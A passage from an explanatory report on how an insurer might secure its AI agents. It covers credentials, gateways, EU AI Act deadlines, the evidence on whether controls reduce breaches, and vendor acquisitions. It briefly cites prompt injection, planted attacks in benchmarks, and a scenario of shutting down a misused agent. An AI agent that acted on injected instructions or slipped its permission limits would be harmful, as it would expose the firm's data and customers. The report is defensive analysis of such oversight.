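The paper by Booth and colleagues contains neither that figure nor any other statistics on deployments. In it, NIST asks readers which tasks organisations currently use agents for, which suggests that it had not already surveyed the agents' credentials. CallSphere also credits the paper with detailed proposals, such as negotiated trust levels and token caching, that aren't in it.

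The 60% could still be close to the truth. Static keys are common, and the figure is at least compatible with IBM's finding that fewer than half of organisations secure nonhuman identities in AI workflows. But a company that cited it in a budget request as a NIST finding would be misattributing it, and nobody could check how CallSphere arrived at it. The insurer would get a more useful number than any survey's by counting how many of its own 40 agents use static keys.

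### Why the EU deadline is not a reason to rush

Sellers can also point to the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to meet standards that include cybersecurity. Most of those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but ComplexDiscovery reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

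An insurer operating in the EU should check whether the duties apply to it before buying anything to meet them. Annex III covers AI that assesses risk and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. An assistant that answers questions about burst pipes and pays plumbers probably falls outside it, but a pricing model elsewhere in the company might be covered.

The postponement doesn't cover every duty. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI. Providers of systems already on the market that generate text, images, audio or video had until 2 December to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Gateways and identity products do little to meet either duty.

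The insurer can use the extra time for its AI inventory, which will probably take longest. ComplexDiscovery reasonably argues that an organisation that can't list its AI systems in 2026 won't be able to document their compliance in 2027. The insurer also needs the list for security.

### Whether the controls reduce incidents

The evidence that these controls work comes mainly from tests and individual cases. In benchmarks, limits on an agent's permissions stopped most or all of the planted attacks, and permission filters kept forbidden documents out of the model's context. In the LiteLLM and Drift thefts, narrower tokens would probably have reduced the damage. None of this evidence measures how much the controls reduce a company's rate of incidents.

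IBM's study comes closer, but it measures cost rather than frequency. ComplexDiscovery reports that breaches cost organisations with identity and access management $225,622 less than average in 2026, the second-largest reduction among the 30 factors studied. The study looks at each factor separately and doesn't adjust for how well run the organisation is. It also can't count breaches that a control prevented, because the sample includes only organisations that had a breach.

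The causes of AI-related breaches offer some indirect support. IBM found that the most common were compromised APIs, applications and plug-ins, and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each. Configuration checks and narrow credentials target these faults. Prompt injection was among the most expensive types of incident, at $5.89 million on average, so a company that fixed only its cloud settings could still face a serious loss.

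Comparing companies that have a control with those that don't can give the wrong answer about whether the control works. In DSIT's survey, 90% of large businesses required two-factor authentication, compared with 43% of those with fewer than ten staff. Yet 69% of the large businesses reported a breach or attack, compared with 42% of the smallest. This is because large companies are more attractive targets and have more people and tools to notice an attack, not because two-factor authentication causes attacks. Similarly, an insurer that starts logging every tool call may report more AI incidents the following year because it can now detect them.

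A proper study would also have to be large. Suppose 5% of companies with agents have an AI-related breach each year, and narrow permissions cut that to 2.5%. Researchers would need about 900 companies with narrow permissions and 900 similar companies without them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. DSIT's sample probably includes only about 500 businesses that had adopted AI, and fewer that ran agents. Cyber insurers may be better placed to run such a study, since they can compare claims from thousands of customers and ask each about its controls.

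Until someone does, the case for the controls rests on how they work. The insurer doesn't need a survey to know that a payments service that refuses anything above $1,800 will prevent a $50,000 theft through the claims assistant. The value of a $60,000 gateway is much harder to judge, because it depends on how often attacks would succeed without it.

### Vendors are combining the products

Large security companies have been buying companies whose products they lacked. Palo Alto Networks completed its $25 billion purchase of CyberArk, which controls powerful accounts for people and machines, on 11 February 2026. In April it bought Koi Security for $231 million, and by October it was using Koi's technology in a product it sold for securing agents on staff computers. Cyera, a data security company, completed its $1 billion purchase of the identity company Oasis Security on 3 September. It had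 also launched a product that monitors agents' tool calls and database queries. According to Software Strategies Blog, which tracked these deals, the buyers of CyberArk and Oasis both connected those purchases to AI agents.

The CyberArk acquisition price is almost nine times Gartner's estimate of all spending on securing AI in 2026, but it doesn't measure demand for agent security. CyberArk's products manage every kind of identity, and most of its value presumably comes from customers who bought them before they had any agents. "Securing agents" is also an attractive way to describe an acquisition to investors. The deals do show that large vendors expect to sell agent identity, data protection and monitoring together.

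Smaller specialists have little time before a large competitor copies their product. Runlayer raised $11 million in November 2025 for a gateway that secures MCP connections, and by March 2026 Cisco had announced MCP controls within an existing product. Runlayer raised another $30 million in June, so investors evidently think the market can support both. Gartner expects established vendors to keep their lead in gateways and governance platforms, and larger companies to buy many of the start-ups in application security and usage control.

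A combined product could help the insurer shut down a misused agent. If the inventory, the identity service and the gateway share one record for each agent, the person on duty may be able to stop new work, cancel credentials and find sub-agents from a single screen. With separate products, someone has to connect them and keep the connections working. But vendors often sell acquired products under one name long before the products work together, so the insurer should ask for a demonstration that disabling an agent ends its access everywhere.

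Buying everything from one supplier also means a single compromise could expose the list of agents, their credentials and their traffic, as the LiteLLM attacks exposed everything behind a gateway. The insurer should keep its own copy of the agent list and audit logs in a format that another product can read, which would also help if a new owner discontinues the supplier's product or raises its price.

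These combinations will make spending harder to measure. If the insurer's identity supplier adds agent credentials to a licence the insurer already pays for, the insurer could give all 40 agents their own identities without adding to Gartner's total for securing AI.
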